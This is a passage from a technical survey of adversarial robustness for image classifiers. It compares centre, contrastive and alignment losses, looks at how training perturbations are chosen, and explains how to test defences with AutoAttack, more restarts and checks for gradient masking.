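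Two results cast doubt on the robust accuracy figures. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy, which it normally lowers. The adversarially trained network's accuracy also fell 28 points, from 74.9 per cent under a one-step attack to 46.7 per cent under ten steps, whereas Mądry and colleagues' network lost about ten points between one step and twenty. Given this steep fall, an attack with more steps might well have found more errors. Mustafa and colleagues also attacked the full training loss, prototypes included, which lowered accuracy only from 46.7 to 44.75 per cent, but that attack also used few steps.

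### Centres fixed at the widest spacing

If the centres never move, the representations cannot gain by growing. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, place the class centres before training and keep them there. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss replaces the classification loss altogether:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|z-\mu_y^*\|^2 .$$

The centres $\mu_1^*, \dots, \mu_K^*$ all have the same length, 10 in the experiments, and their directions maximise the smallest angle between any two. Two centres lie at opposite ends of a line, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. For $K$ classes, the cosine between any two centres is $-1/(K-1)$. With ten classes, the centres are 96.4 degrees and a distance of 14.9 apart, so a representation at its own centre can move by up to 7.45 in any direction and remain closest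 to it. That distance is only about 5 per cent more than the 14.1 between one-hot centres of the same length, which are at right angles to each other.

The case that Pang and colleagues make for this loss begins with a fault in the usual one. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A representation can therefore slide parallel to a decision boundary at no cost, and it can usually lower the loss by moving further out. Pictures of one class end up thinly spread. Under the centre loss, a picture with loss $C$ lies on a sphere around its centre, and the density of training pictures there is proportional to

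$$\frac{N_k\,p_k(C)}{C^{(d-1)/2}},$$

where $N_k$ is the number of pictures in the class, $p_k(C)$ the fraction of them per unit of loss near $C$, and $d$ the number of dimensions. As the loss falls, the same pictures crowd into a much smaller volume. Earlier theory had suggested that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning, and Pang and colleagues hope that a dense region supplies enough examples locally.

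But the encoder creates this density by moving representations closer together, without adding new pictures. It could place every training picture exactly on its centre and still map a slightly altered picture far away. Ordinary networks that undergo neural collapse place training pictures almost exactly on their centres, yet they have no robustness.

The argument for the squared distance is better. Its gradient, $z-\mu_y^*$, grows with the distance, so training pulls hardest on the pictures that an attack has moved furthest. ACSR's unsquared distance lacks this property. Squared errors let outliers dominate, which is why statisticians often avoid them, but here the outliers are the perturbed pictures that training most needs to correct.

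Pulling both versions of a picture towards one centre also matches them to each other. For any centre,

$$\|z-\mu\|^2 + \|z'-\mu\|^2 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\|z-z'\|^2 ,$$

so a small class loss on the clean and perturbed pictures forces a small pairwise distance. If the left side is 2, the two representations are at most 2 apart.

| CIFAR-10, 50-step untargeted PGD | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
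| Ordinary loss | 92.9 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Centre loss, random fixed centres | 92.3 | 18.4 | 11.6 |
| Centre loss, widest centres | 92.7 | 24.8 | 17.5 |
| Adversarial training on untargeted attacks, ordinary loss | 80.9 | 53.9 | 21.5 |
| Adversarial training on untargeted attacks, centre loss | 81.8 | 55.0 | 27.7 |
| Adversarial training on targeted attacks, ordinary loss | 83.7 | 47.8 | 16.0 |
| Adversarial training on targeted attacks, centre loss | 83.0 | 53.5 | 45.1 |

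Pang and colleagues tested their networks by attacking the centre loss itself rather than the usual classification loss. At 8/255, networks with random centres had three-quarters of the accuracy of networks with the most widely spaced centres. Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from the fixed targets and the squared distance. Tramèr and colleagues later defeated the version without adversarial training, so the gain in the second and third rows is not real robustness.

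In the last row, doubling the perturbation limit lowered accuracy by 31.8 points with the ordinary loss but by only 8.4 points with the centre loss. A drop this small is more likely to mean that the attack is missing adversarial examples than that the network is robust to them. The comparison on untargeted attacks is more believable, and it shows the centre loss adding 1.1 points at the perturbation limit used in training.

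Equally spaced centres, like one-hot ones, do not reflect which classes are alike. For CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups of five, Pang and colleagues suggest spreading 20 group centres widely and arranging five class centres closely around each. They also propose letting each centre move a little, with a penalty on its distance from the planned position, but they tested neither idea.

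### Compactness and contrastive losses

Other methods use no centres and compare the pictures in a batch directly. Bui, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness*, combine a pairwise loss with one that acts on classes. The local part is the distance $\|z-z'\|$ between a picture and its perturbed version. The global part is an average over random pairs of pictures,

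$$w_{ij}\,\|z_i-z_j\|,$$

with $w_{ij}=1$ if the two share a class and about −0.01 if they don't. They add the global part because matching alone might let representations scatter across the whole space. With ten equally common classes, one random pair in ten shares a class, so the pulls have about eleven times the total weight of the pushes.

On handwritten digits, with a perturbation limit of 0.325, adversarial training alone gave 88.1 per cent robust accuracy. The local part raised this to 91.43 and the global part to 94.52. Terms that keep decision boundaries out of dense regions brought it to 94.96. Training used a limit of 0.3, however, and at that limit the full method raised accuracy by only 2.4 points, from 94.15 to 96.55.

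The gains on CIFAR-10 depended on the network. With a small convolutional network, the full method raised accuracy from 18.73 to 22.58 per cent under an attack that tries every wrong class in turn. With a residual network, which was already much more robust, accuracy rose from 41.20 to 41.43 per cent. A TRADES version of that network gained 2.65 points but lost 1.25 points of clean accuracy.

In a later paper, *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2021) asked how pulling and pushing relate to robustness. They measured the average distance between pictures of the same class, including perturbed versions, and divided it by the average distance between pictures of different classes. Adversarial training shrank both distances, so it tightened the classes but also brought them closer together, which helps the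 attacker. Robust accuracy rose as the ratio fell, both during training and when they varied the attack's strength.

Part of this correlation is automatic, because a successful attack moves a picture farther from its own class and closer to another. The ratio on perturbed pictures would therefore rise with every error even if it had no influence on robustness.

Their loss lowers the ratio by contrasting each picture with the rest of the batch. For an anchor $z_i$ with a set $P$ of positives and the set $A$ of all the pictures compared, it is

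$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j\in P}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in A}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)} .$$

The positives are the anchor's own perturbed (or clean) version and all pictures of its class, clean and perturbed. The similarity $\mathrm{sim}$ can be the cosine of the angle between two representations, and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.07. At this temperature, a negative with a similarity of 0.9 repels the anchor about 300 times as strongly as one with 0.5, because $\exp(0.4/0.07) \approx 303$. The nearest negatives therefore have the most influence, without an explicit search for them. Mao and colleagues get a similar effect by choosing the nearest negative.

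Bui and colleagues still found it useful to drop most of the comparisons. A dog and a shark are already so different that separating them further helps the network little, and the attack may move two dogs towards different classes, which makes each a poor target for the other. Their preferred version therefore keeps only the anchor's own counterpart and the pictures that the network currently gives the same label as the anchor. By the end of training, this left about 11 of 26 positives and 14 of 229 negatives per anchor.

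On CIFAR-10 with a small residual network, the selection raised accuracy from 52.7 to 53.7 per cent under 250 steps of PGD. Adversarial training reached 48.1 per cent, TRADES 51.9 and the group's earlier compactness method 51.5. The selection seemed to add 1.1 points under AutoAttack, but that test used only 1,000 images, and chance alone can shift accuracy by about 1.6 points on a sample that size. With a much larger network and the full test set, a simplified version did about as well as LBGAT, which needs no comparisons between images.

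### Pulling together or pushing apart

If wide separation made a network robust, the method that achieves the most separation should stand out. Adv-DPNP comes close to the maximum. In this method, Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, make each class's weight vector in the last layer double as its prototype $c_k$, and rescale all prototypes to the same length. This ensures that the decision boundaries fit the prototypes. For a clean picture and its perturbed version alike, the loss contains

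$$L(\theta,x,y) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|z-c_y\|^2 .$$

TRADES's divergence term then penalizes differences between the predictions for the clean and perturbed versions of a picture, and a further term pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival. This term takes the square root of the difference in each coordinate, so it pushes hardest where two prototypes are close. Gradients from perturbed pictures update the encoder but not the prototypes, which change only in response to clean pictures. This is meant to keep the attack from shifting the target, and Waseda and colleagues stop the gradient on the clean side of a pairwise loss for much the same reason.

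Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues compared the geometry of several ResNet-18 networks. The spread ratio in the table is the variance within classes divided by the variance between class means, measured on test images under a PGD attack. A lower value means tighter and better separated classes.

| CIFAR-10 | Smallest angle between classes | Spread ratio under attack | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
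| Ordinary training | 75.5° | 0.597 | 94.39 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 64.9° | 0.161 | 83.78 | 48.20 |
| TRADES | 74.1° | 0.254 | 81.38 | 49.00 |
| Adv-DPNP | 94.5° | 0.084 | 84.63 | 49.18 |

The smallest angle in Adv-DPNP is within two degrees of the best possible 96.4, and its spread ratio is a third of TRADES's, but its robust accuracy is only 0.18 points higher. The ordinary network has wider angles than the adversarially trained one but no robustness. TRADES has a worse spread ratio than adversarial training but is slightly more robust, the opposite of what the rule that Bui and colleagues proposed in 2021 would imply. Their ratio may track robustness within a single training run, but a similar ratio does not correctly rank these methods by robustness.

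The results on CIFAR-100 are similar. The smallest angle was 89.5 degrees with Adv-DPNP, compared with 59.5 with TRADES. Adv-DPNP's robust accuracy of 25.39 per cent was above TRADES's 25.06 but below the 25.73 of an older method that gives all representations and weight vectors a fixed length. The benefit was clearer in clean accuracy, which was 1.8 points above the best competitor on CIFAR-100 and 0.85 points above it on CIFAR-10. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues report no run without the push between prototypes, so the gain may instead come from the pull towards them or from training on clean and perturbed pictures together.

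The evidence in favour of pushing comes mainly from Mao and colleagues. Their two triplet versions pull in the same way and differ only in the choice of negative, and using the nearest negative raised accuracy by 4.5 points under PGD with 20 starts. However, this push moves a perturbed picture away from its nearest negative, so the encoder has to respond differently to the perturbation. Moving two prototypes apart requires much less, because a space of 512 dimensions has ample room for ten widely spaced directions, and a network can rotate its classes into them without resisting perturbations any better.

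The same difference may explain why Adv-DPNP's much tighter classes helped so little. Its squared distance pulls on every picture, including those that the network already classifies correctly under attack. Pulling these closer to their prototype reduces the average spread but cannot raise robust accuracy, which depends only on whether each picture is classified correctly under attack. The triplet loss is zero for a picture that is already closer to its own class by the required margin, so training focuses on pictures that an attack can still cause the network to misclassify.

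## Generating the perturbed inputs used in training

An alignment loss can only shrink the representation displacements that the training attack produces. Most of the methods above run PGD on the classification loss and apply the alignment loss to the resulting perturbation. Some researchers instead attack the representation, searching for the perturbation that moves it furthest from that of the clean input. Networks trained this way can remain vulnerable to attacks that aim to change the predicted label, even though the approach seems well suited to an alignment loss.

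### Classification loss or distance

The classification loss is an imperfect guide to errors. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.11, one rival with 0.09 and eight other classes with 0.10 each. The network still classifies the input correctly, though with low confidence, and its loss is $-\ln 0.11 \approx 2.21$. A second perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a rival 0.51. The classification is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.71, so an attack that maximises the loss would return the first perturbation and miss the error.

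This example follows one in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023), which points out that the loss is an upper bound on the error. Lowering that bound during training limits the error, but raising it during an attack doesn't necessarily increase the error. The paper's attack instead maximises the margin $s_j - s_y$ over all wrong classes $j$ and all perturbations within the size limit. If the largest margin is above zero, the perturbed picture is an adversarial example, and otherwise none exists within that limit. In practice, the attack runs one search per wrong class, nine on CIFAR-10, and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin.

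Networks trained on this attack were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training, so the flaw in the classification loss seems to do little harm in practice. The flaw disappears when there are only two classes, because the loss is then $\ln(1+e^{-g})$, which rises exactly when the logit gap $g$ falls.

Distance in representation space can mislead an attack even with two classes. Say a picture of a dog has the representation $(1, 0)$, and "dog" leads "cat" by $2z_1$. The lead is 2 and the safe displacement is 1. Two perturbations fit within the size limit, but they need opposite changes to the same pixels, so an attacker has to choose one:

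| Perturbation | Movement | Distance | Lead of "dog" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways | $(0, 5)$ | 5 | 2 |
| Towards "cat" | $(-1.5, 0)$ | 1.5 | −1 |

An attack that maximises distance returns the sideways perturbation, which is harmless. Training with an alignment loss shrinks the sideways movement, and once that movement falls below 1.5, the attack finds the harmful perturbation instead. If training then brings the largest movement below 1, no perturbation can change the label. Training with a classification loss alone does little to shrink the sideways movement, because the network already labels the sideways picture correctly, so the attack can return the same harmless perturbation in every round.

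There are still arguments for attacking the representation. A perturbation computed from the correct label may contain information about that label, which the network can learn to use instead of the picture, a problem called label leaking. Another argument, from *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025), is that training pictures should disrupt every fragile feature so that none still predicts the label. An attack that stops at the nearest decision boundary may disrupt only a few.

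### Feature scattering

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, perturb a whole batch together, without using labels. Their attack maximises the optimal transport distance between the clean and perturbed batches. This is the lowest total cost of moving one set of points onto the other:

$$\mathcal{D} = \min_{T}\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\big(1-\cos(z_i, z'_j)\big).$$

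Here $z_i$ and $z'_j$ are the features that the network computes for clean picture $i$ and perturbed picture $j$ just before the softmax. $T_{ij}$ is the share of the batch that moves from one to the other. With $n$ equally weighted pictures, each row and each column of $T$ sums to $1/n$. Training repeats four steps:

1. Move every picture to a random point within the size limit.
2. Find the cheapest matching $T$ with the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast approximate method.
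3. Change every colour value by the full 8 in the direction that raises $\mathcal{D}$, and return any that overshoot to the limit.
4. Update the weights to lower the classification loss on the perturbed pictures.

The last step has no alignment loss, so a harmless sideways movement can persist. Because of the matching, the transport distance $\mathcal{D}$ can also be larger for a harmless perturbation than for one that causes errors. Suppose a clean dog lies at an angle of 0 degrees, a clean cat at 60, and the decision boundary at 30. If the attack swaps their positions, the network mislabels both pictures, but $\mathcal{D}$ is zero because the perturbed batch occupies the same positions as the clean one. If the attack moves each picture 30 degrees outwards, to −30 and 90, both labels stay correct and $\mathcal{D}$ is 0.13. This is an extreme case, since a single step seldom achieves a full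 swap, but it shows that the objective does not reward moving pictures into each other's classes.

Zhang and Wang compared several training perturbations on CIFAR-10, with everything else the same. The last column gives accuracy under PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss.

| Training perturbation | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 95.3 | 29.9 | 18.3 | 26.2 |
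| Highest classification loss | 86.9 | 56.0 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| Furthest from own clean picture | 87.4 | 57.5 | 56.0 | 50.6 |
| Furthest from all clean pictures equally | 90.0 | 57.1 | 54.7 | 51.4 |
| Optimal transport | 90.0 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 60.6 |

Replacing the classification loss with plain distance made almost no difference to robustness. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from the transport matching.

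Several figures suggest that the attacks failed to find some adversarial examples. Random noise should give almost no protection at 8/255, yet the network trained with it kept 29.9 per cent accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. All five networks were trained with heavily softened labels, with about half of the target probability spread over other classes, which may have made the gradients less useful. On CIFAR-100, the transport network's accuracy was 46.2 per cent under PGD but 30.6 per cent under the Carlini–Wagner loss. On SVHN, going from 20 to 100 steps of PGD lowered the same network's accuracy from 62.9 to 52.0 per cent. *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 36.64 per cent, below the 44.04 per cent of ordinary adversarial training.

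### Latent-distribution training

Feature scattering compares one batch at a time. Qian and colleagues wanted a measure that reflects the whole dataset, so their method, ATLD, trains a second network called a discriminator. It receives a hidden representation and estimates the probability $D_W$ that the picture behind it was perturbed. The attack takes one full-size step to raise that probability:

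$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \log D_W(f_\theta(x))\big).$$

The discriminator then learns to separate clean representations from perturbed ones. The classifier learns to label the perturbed pictures correctly and to make the two kinds of representation indistinguishable. ATLD thus includes an alignment loss, but it matches the overall distributions and has no target for any single picture. The discriminator also learns to predict the class, because distributions with many separate clusters are hard to compare, but only its clean-or-perturbed output guides the attack.

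That output is a questionable guide for the attack. A discriminator that classifies representations only as clean or perturbed would give a low score to the perturbed trucks that Mao and colleagues found among clean birds, so the attack would tend to avoid such perturbations. The training perturbations are more likely to put representations where there are no clean images of any class, unlike successful attacks on the label.

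On CIFAR-10, ATLD's reported accuracy was 86.42 per cent on clean images, 79.48 under 20-step PGD and 70.49 under AutoAttack. The strongest competitor without extra training data had 57.20 under AutoAttack. However, ATLD's scores include a correction at test time, so they don't measure the effect of the training perturbations alone. Before classifying an image, the system changes its pixels, within the usual limit, to make the discriminator's output more like its output for a clean image. Qian and colleagues report that ATLD without the correction still generally beats feature scattering, though the correction gave a considerable boost under PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks.

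On SVHN, accuracy was higher under the one-step attack (89.07 per cent) than on clean pictures (85.85 per cent). This is hard to explain as robustness, and it means the attack was not finding the worst perturbations. Qian and colleagues also ran attacks that combine the classifier's loss with the discriminator's, and these lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by less than half a point. But adding the discriminator's loss is not the same as attacking the corrected picture that the classifier receives.

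On CIFAR-10 with one graphics card, an epoch, or pass through the training data, took 21 minutes 37 seconds with ATLD, 25 minutes 14 seconds with feature scattering and 28 minutes 53 seconds with adversarial training using 7-step PGD. But ATLD trained for 400 epochs, while Zhang and Wang used 200 for feature scattering and 100 for adversarial training. At those speeds, ATLD's full run would take the longest, at about 144 hours, compared with 84 for feature scattering and 48 for adversarial training.

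### Adversarial Feature Alignment

An attack on the representation can also use the labels. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) moves each perturbed picture away from clean pictures of its own class and towards clean pictures of other classes. The attack maximises the contrastive loss that Bui and colleagues minimise in training, except that it compares the perturbed picture only with clean ones and sets the temperature $\tau$ to 0.5. A small extra network maps the representations to vectors of length 1 before the comparison.

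In the earlier two-class example, with a clean dog at $(1,0)$ and a clean cat at $(-1,0)$, this objective gives the sideways perturbation a loss of 0.38 and the one towards "cat" a loss of 4.02. The attack therefore returns the harmful perturbation, the one towards "cat", even though its displacement is smaller.

Training has two stages:

1. Make two randomly altered copies of each picture, and perturb two of the three versions with 10 steps of PGD on the loss above.
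2. Update the encoder to lower that loss, with a weight of 2, together with an ordinary contrastive loss on clean pictures, with a weight of 1. Repeat for 400 epochs.
3. Freeze the encoder and fit the linear layer by ordinary adversarial training, for 5 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 25 on CIFAR-100.

The first two steps form the first stage, and the third is the second stage. With ResNet-18, the results were as follows.

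| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.77 | 38.15 | 57.69 | 14.57 |
| TRADES | 80.84 | 40.03 | 57.04 | 15.58 |
| Adversarial Feature Alignment | 91.01 | 52.05 | 66.14 | 19.02 |

The 12-point lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10 is measured against a weak baseline. Waseda, Dong and Zarei Sabzevar, each with colleagues, measured 48.5 to 49 per cent for TRADES on the same dataset and network, which would reduce the lead to about three points. When Park and colleagues also added their loss to a strong recipe that runs TRADES with a million synthetic images, clean accuracy rose from 90.91 to 91.79 per cent, while AutoAttack accuracy fell from 63.07 to 62.94 per cent.

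Park and colleagues then attacked the trained CIFAR-10 network with 20 steps of PGD on their own loss. This attack succeeded on 28.99 per cent of images, whereas PGD on the classification loss succeeded on 42.23 per cent. They interpret the lower figure as evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows the method. A less favourable interpretation is that the network resists the kind of attack used in training much better than one that targets the classification loss, even though the training attack also uses labels.

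In their CIFAR-10 ablation, attacking the contrastive loss gave better results than attacking the classification loss, but the difference may not come from the attack. The full method, which attacks the contrastive loss, reached 91.01 per cent accuracy on clean pictures and 57.77 per cent under PGD. The version that attacked the classification loss, and trained on that loss plus a contrastive term on clean pictures, reached 84.46 and 41.42 per cent. That version also trained the whole network together for 100 epochs, without the 400 epochs of separate encoder training used in the full method.

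The encoder stage takes a long time. Park and colleagues report 194 seconds for ResNet-18, presumably per epoch, which would come to about 22 hours for 400 epochs. They describe the method as somewhat slower than standard adversarial training but more than twice as fast as earlier contrastive methods.

### How many steps

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained over 150 robust networks and chose 10 steps of PGD, each of size 2/255. They note that using fewer than seven steps often produces gradient masking unless researchers take special care during training, and that using more than ten did not significantly improve results in their experiments.

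*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) helps explain the lower limit. It measured the gap between the classification loss around each image and a linear approximation of that loss. The gap was on the order of 10 after training with one or two steps, and on the order of 0.1 with four or more. When the loss surface curves sharply, the gradient at one point poorly predicts the loss a short distance away, so PGD can miss perturbations that change the predicted label.

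Mądry and colleagues found that training with one step can also leave a network with no robustness to PGD, a failure the survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) calls catastrophic overfitting. Feature scattering and ATLD both use one step, so they combine an objective that can miss label changes with a weak search. A better loss helps more when the budget allows only one step. In *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022), replacing the classification loss with a margin loss smoothed the loss surface more in one-step training than in training with several steps.

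### Which label, and which loss

A targeted attack may miss another wrong class that is easier to reach. If it picks its target at random from nine wrong classes, it has only a one-in-nine chance of picking the easiest. In experiments by Pang and colleagues with the ordinary loss, training on targeted attacks left the network about six points less robust to untargeted PGD than training on untargeted ones. Running a search for every wrong class avoids this problem, but on CIFAR-100 it takes 99 searches per image. An untargeted attack is therefore the sensible default.

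It is less clear whether the attack should include the alignment term. TRADES maximises the same divergence that it penalises, which works reasonably well because the divergence depends on the output probabilities. In Gowal and colleagues' runs without extra data, TRADES was 1.1 points more robust than adversarial training but 2.1 points less accurate on clean images. A distance between hidden representations is less closely tied to the label. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2019) therefore formulates two attacks for each image, one maximising the classification loss and the other maximising the feature distance. This covers both kinds of perturbation but roughly doubles the computation needed for the search.

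Adding the classification loss and the distance together in a single attack takes less computation, but the result depends on their relative weight. In the two-class example, the sideways perturbation has a classification loss of 0.13 and a distance of 5. The perturbation towards "cat" has a loss of 1.31 and a distance of 1.5. If the attack maximises the loss plus $\lambda$ times the distance, any $\lambda$ above about 0.34 selects the harmless sideways perturbation. Adding a second term may also fail to strengthen the attack. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) tested a defence with an attack that included the defence's consistency term, and this attack was not significantly stronger than one on the classification loss alone.

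The safest choice is to run several steps of untargeted PGD on the classification loss and apply the alignment loss to the resulting image, as Mao and colleagues do. This leaves some large shifts in the hidden representation unpenalised, but mostly ones that are unlikely to change the predicted label.

### When the training attack is too weak

An added defence can undermine adversarial training by weakening the attack that training relies on. Tramèr and colleagues studied a ResNet-18 that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradients become useless to PGD. With adversarial training, the network had a reported accuracy of 50.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using gradients averaged over 20,000 random perturbations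 at each step, accuracy fell to 0.16 per cent. Plain adversarial training of the same architecture typically leaves around 40 per cent or more, so the added defence removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training.

An alignment loss can do similar damage without any unusual component. If the training attack misses the harmful perturbations, the classification and alignment losses can both become small even though the network is still vulnerable. Testing the network against a stronger attack during training can expose the problem early. Gowal and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD on 1,024 held-out images throughout training and kept the weights with the highest robust accuracy. For a network trained on representation distance, the stronger attack should try to change the predicted label, because a longer search for the largest displacement could miss the same perturbations.

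## Testing a trained network with attacks built for its defence

Once training has finished, an evaluator can spend far more computation on each picture than the training attack could. A failed attack is still hard to interpret, because the network may be robust or the attack may have searched badly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that the burden is unequal: a single successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Nobody can try every attack, so a sensible test works through the known reasons for failure:

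1. Run AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks.
2. Raise the number of steps and random restarts until accuracy stops falling.
3. Repeat the attack with different losses.
4. Run an attack that uses no gradients.
5. Attack the quantity that the defence actually uses to decide on a label.

A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly in every run.

### AutoAttack

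PGD leaves the evaluator to choose a step size and a loss, and a bad choice makes a network look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed these choices by combining four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the classification loss takes 100 steps and adjusts their size as it goes.
- Auto-PGD on a loss that ignores the scale of the logits takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
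- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again for nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack sees only the network's scores. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries.

Auto-PGD begins with steps of twice the perturbation limit, large enough to cross the whole allowed region. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving. It then continues from the point with the highest loss so far. The attack therefore searches widely at first and more finely towards the end.

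The second attack uses the difference of logits ratio. In its simplest form, this is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{s_y-\max_{k\neq y}s_k}{s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}},$$

where $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. It is positive only when the network mislabels the picture. If the correct class has a logit of 12 and the next two have 8 and 2, the ratio is −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.4, while the classification loss drops from about 0.02 to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic.

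Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. Robust accuracy was below the published figure for all but one, and by more than ten points for 13 of them. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not present it as the strongest possible attack. An attack designed for a particular defence can be stronger. AutoAttack left a network that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer with 18.50 per cent accuracy, but the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defence left only 0.16 per cent.

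### More steps and more restarts

An attack has converged when extra steps no longer find extra errors. Tramèr and colleagues show how far an unconverged attack can be from the truth, using a group of networks trained to disagree with one another on the wrong classes. Its published accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4 per cent with a perturbation limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual one. The original attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the limit. An attack that starts at the clean picture can only just reach the edge of the allowed region with such steps, and only if it never changes direction. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened it one change at a time:

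| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| 250 steps, three attempts per picture | 7 |
| Boundary attack added | 5 |
| Boundary attack repeated | 0 |

Running the attack for more than 250 steps made no difference, so an evaluator who checked only for convergence would have stopped at 10 per cent. The remaining errors came from restarts and from a different attack, which starts from a heavily perturbed picture that the network already mislabels and follows the decision boundary back towards the clean one.

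Restarts matter most when the loss surface has many separate peaks. If only one random start in a thousand leads PGD to an adversarial example for a picture, a single start will almost certainly miss it, 100 starts will find it about 10 per cent of the time, and 10,000 starts will almost always find it. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found pictures like this when they tested networks trained with a penalty on the size of the logits. On MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, such a network had 70.6 per cent accuracy under PGD with its default 40 small steps. A larger step size and 200 steps reduced this to 39.0 per cent, and adding 10,000 restarts reduced it to 5.0 per cent. An adversarially trained network went from 95.2 to 88.0 per cent under the same changes, so a decline of a few points is normal even for a defence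 that works.

### Other losses and no gradients

PGD on the classification loss follows the gradient

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x s_y + \sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,\nabla_x s_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, $1-p_y$ and all the other probabilities are close to zero, and so is the gradient. A computer may round it to exactly zero, in which case PGD doesn't move at all.

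Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant changes no label and makes the network no more robust, but it can make the gradients of the classification loss vanish. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 network whose gradients were zero for nearly every colour value. PGD became effective again when they divided the logits by a constant before the attack. Without that correction, Auto-PGD on the classification loss left 79.67 per cent accuracy, close to the 81.30 per cent on clean images, while Auto-PGD on the logit-ratio loss left 41.16 per cent. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the results of the same two attacks differed by half a point. A wide gap between the accuracies under the two losses is therefore a reason to distrust the higher figure.

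The Carlini–Wagner loss also avoids the softmax, but Croce and Hein found it less reliable than the logit ratio. Across 43 networks, accuracy under attacks using the Carlini–Wagner loss was up to 21 points higher than under attacks using the logit ratio, and at most 5 points lower.

Square Attack and other gradient-free methods are a useful check because misleading gradients cannot affect them. For the network that keeps only the largest outputs, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44 per cent, while FAB, which relies on gradients, found no errors. But gradient-free methods search less efficiently, so they can easily miss errors too. When Mosbach and colleagues tried one that estimates gradients from the network's scores, the accuracy of the MNIST network with the logit penalty fell to 54.1 per cent. This was lower than with default PGD but far above the 5.0 per cent that PGD reached with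 many restarts.

### Warning signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a network has adversarial examples, but its gradients are no use for finding them. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven depended on gradient masking. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

The gradient an attacker relies on can fail in three ways. It can be missing or wrong, because the network contains a step that cannot be differentiated or loses numerical precision. It can be random, because the defence makes a random choice each time it runs. It can also vanish or explode in a very deep computation. An attacker can get around the first problem by running the step as usual and replacing it with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient, and the second by averaging the gradient over many random choices.

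An alignment loss involves no such component, but training can still produce masking by accident. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of it:

- A one-step attack finds more errors than an attack with many steps. The longer attack should do at least as well, so it has probably got stuck at a poor local solution.
- A black-box attack finds more errors than a white-box one. The white-box attacker has all the same information and the gradients as well, so the gradients must be leading the search astray.
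- An attack with no perturbation limit fails on some pictures. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a dog with one of a truck, so any remaining accuracy is a failure of the attack.
- Random sampling finds errors that PGD misses. Random changes mostly cancel out inside a network, so if 100,000 random points include an adversarial example, a working gradient attack should have found one much sooner.
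- A much larger perturbation limit barely increases the number of errors. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, along with vastly more, so accuracy should fall clearly.

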